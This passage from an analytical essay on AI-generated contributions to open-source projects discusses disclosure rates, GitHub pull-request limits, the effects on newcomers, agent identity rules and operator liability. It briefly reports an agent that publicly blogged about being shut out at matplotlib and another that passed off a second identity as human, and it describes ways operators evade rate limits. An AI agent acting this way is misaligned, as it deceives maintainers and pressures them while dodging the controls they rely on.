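Projects that can't recognise AI code have to rely on disclosure, but only about one in seven contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed their AI use at the outset. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the October survey by Rahman and colleagues, suggests one reason not to disclose it. Respondents imagined changes that had passed their automated tests and rated how willing they would be to accept them without further explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

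| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The real effect of authorship is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned explanation from a human. Respondents were also judging imagined changes, not making actual decisions. Still, a contributor who expects this reaction has a reason to hide their use of AI, and a project that can't detect it will impose the extra scrutiny mainly on people who disclose it.

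Even so, written policies may help. Chen and colleagues found more disclosure in projects with explicit AI policies, according to Rahman and colleagues. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that adopt one may also have maintainers who ask about AI more often.

### Do limits stop agents or only honest people?

GitHub blocks an agent from opening more pull requests once it reaches GitHub's limit, so the agent can't ignore the limit as it can a contributing guide. Pull requests from Copilot and other vendors' agents count towards their user's total. A self-running agent with its own account has its own allowance, however, and its operator can get around the limit by sending work to other projects, submitting drafts or setting up more accounts.

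Limits therefore work best on well-meaning people who haven't thought about how much work they are creating. If Lamb is right about contributors' intentions, such people would account for a large part of the problem. But a limit also delays a careful contributor who has found five separate bugs, while an agent loses nothing by waiting.

The two most serious cases, at matplotlib and in the July test, each involved only one pull request, so a limit on the number of pull requests would have made no difference. Allowing only collaborators to open pull requests would have blocked both. At matplotlib, it would also have blocked the beginner the maintainer had reserved the task for, and it couldn't have stopped the agent from publishing a blog post about being shut out.

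An operator can get an exemption based on account age simply by waiting. An exemption based on merged pull requests is harder to get, because maintainers must have already accepted the account's work in the same project.

### What happens to newcomers?

The best available measurement comes from a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues. It found that people who contributed to a project only once had a merge rate 18.18% lower than the estimated rate without the surge in AI contributions. Maintainers may have become stricter with these contributors, or the contributions may have got worse. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of GitHub's controls.

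Projects could lose many people without losing much code. An earlier study cited in the survey found that casual contributors made up 48.98% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.73% of the commits. In another study, about 30% of people whose pull requests had not been accepted said the experience had discouraged them. GitHub concedes that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith.

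Some controls hinder beginners more than others. A limit of three pull requests doesn't affect a beginner's first one, but a collaborators-only rule excludes beginners completely. Under a vouching scheme, they first need someone to notice them and vouch for them.

Maintainers disagree about how to treat newcomers. Lamb, who gives established accounts priority, is confident that motivated beginners will "find a way". The survey's respondents gave less weight to a contributor's profile. Only 23.4% considered an active GitHub profile highly influential when judging a newcomer's AI-written pull request, while 82.4% said the same of a professional response to initial feedback. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output without much involvement, 55.6% would ask for a demonstration of understanding before reviewing it. Only 12.6% would close work that looked like unmodified AI output.

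The signals that reviewers value most take a lot of work to collect. Software can check an account's age instantly, but to see how well a newcomer responds to feedback, somebody first has to read the code and write that feedback. A project with 500 open pull requests may have to settle for checking account age.

Newcomers who do get a review may also learn less from it. Of the 195 respondents who described how AI had changed the way they communicate in review, 27.7% reported becoming more direct or teaching less. The Godot Foundation, the organisation behind the Godot game engine, calls AI contributions demoralising to review in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026). It wants to reduce its maintainers' workload while keeping a route for mentoring beginners. These are reports of what reviewers do and feel, and nobody has yet measured whether fewer newcomers become maintainers as a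 result.

### Finding the person responsible

GitHub's terms of service have long allowed machine accounts, which are used only for automated tasks. The terms require a person to create each account, accept the terms and take responsibility for what it does. But they don't require that person's name to appear on the profile, so a maintainer may have nobody to contact, as happened at matplotlib until the operator came forward.

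Raskin and colleagues note that Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, has changed its terms to ban contributions generated by language models. Its staff have the same difficulty as maintainers in recognising these contributions.

A platform could require agents to carry a visible label and their operators to register privately. Maintainers would then know they were dealing with a machine, and the platform could forward complaints to the operator without revealing who the operator is. This would help with careless operators who are willing to register, but a malicious operator could claim that the account belonged to a human, as the July agent did with its second identity.

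### Should operators be liable?

Shambaugh has called for operators to be liable for what their agents do. The case for this is strong because the operator chooses the agent's permissions, decides how closely to supervise it and can switch it off, while the maintainer who receives its pull request can do none of these things.

The effect of making operators liable would depend on the legal standard. If the law required proof that the operator intended the harm, an operator could avoid responsibility by never reading what the agent wrote, as the matplotlib operator says they did. A duty to take reasonable care would cover an operator who told an agent to blog about its work and then left it unsupervised. Holding operators responsible regardless of care would be simpler to enforce, but it could punish someone who supervised their agent well and still had it taken over by an attacker.

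Liability might require identity checks, and privacy is a serious objection to them. Many people contribute to open source under pseudonyms, some to avoid harassment or a hostile government. Checking only the owners of machine accounts would spare these contributors, but operators could avoid the check by registering their agents' accounts as human. Checking everyone would close that gap, but it would force people who have done nothing wrong to identify themselves. If a platform instead kept its existing account records and disclosed them only under a court order, pseudonymous contributors would be safer, but victims would have to pay for a legal case before learning whom to sue.

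Rules are also difficult to enforce on freely distributed software. When an operator runs OpenClaw on their own computer with a model whose weights anyone can download, no company has to approve the agent or can shut it down remotely. If OpenClaw's developers added a registration requirement, an operator could remove it from their own copy. Making the developers liable instead would burden people who never saw the agent's instructions, and might discourage volunteers from publishing such software.

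This objection is stronger against controlling the software than against holding operators liable. An agent still needs an account on a platform to contribute, and the platform can suspend that account or preserve its records for a court. But liability is a weak threat if courts rarely reach anyone. If victims could trace only one in a hundred anonymous operators, a $10,000 penalty would cost an operator an average of $100 per attack. Liability would mainly influence people who run agents under their real names, and they already have a reputation to protect.
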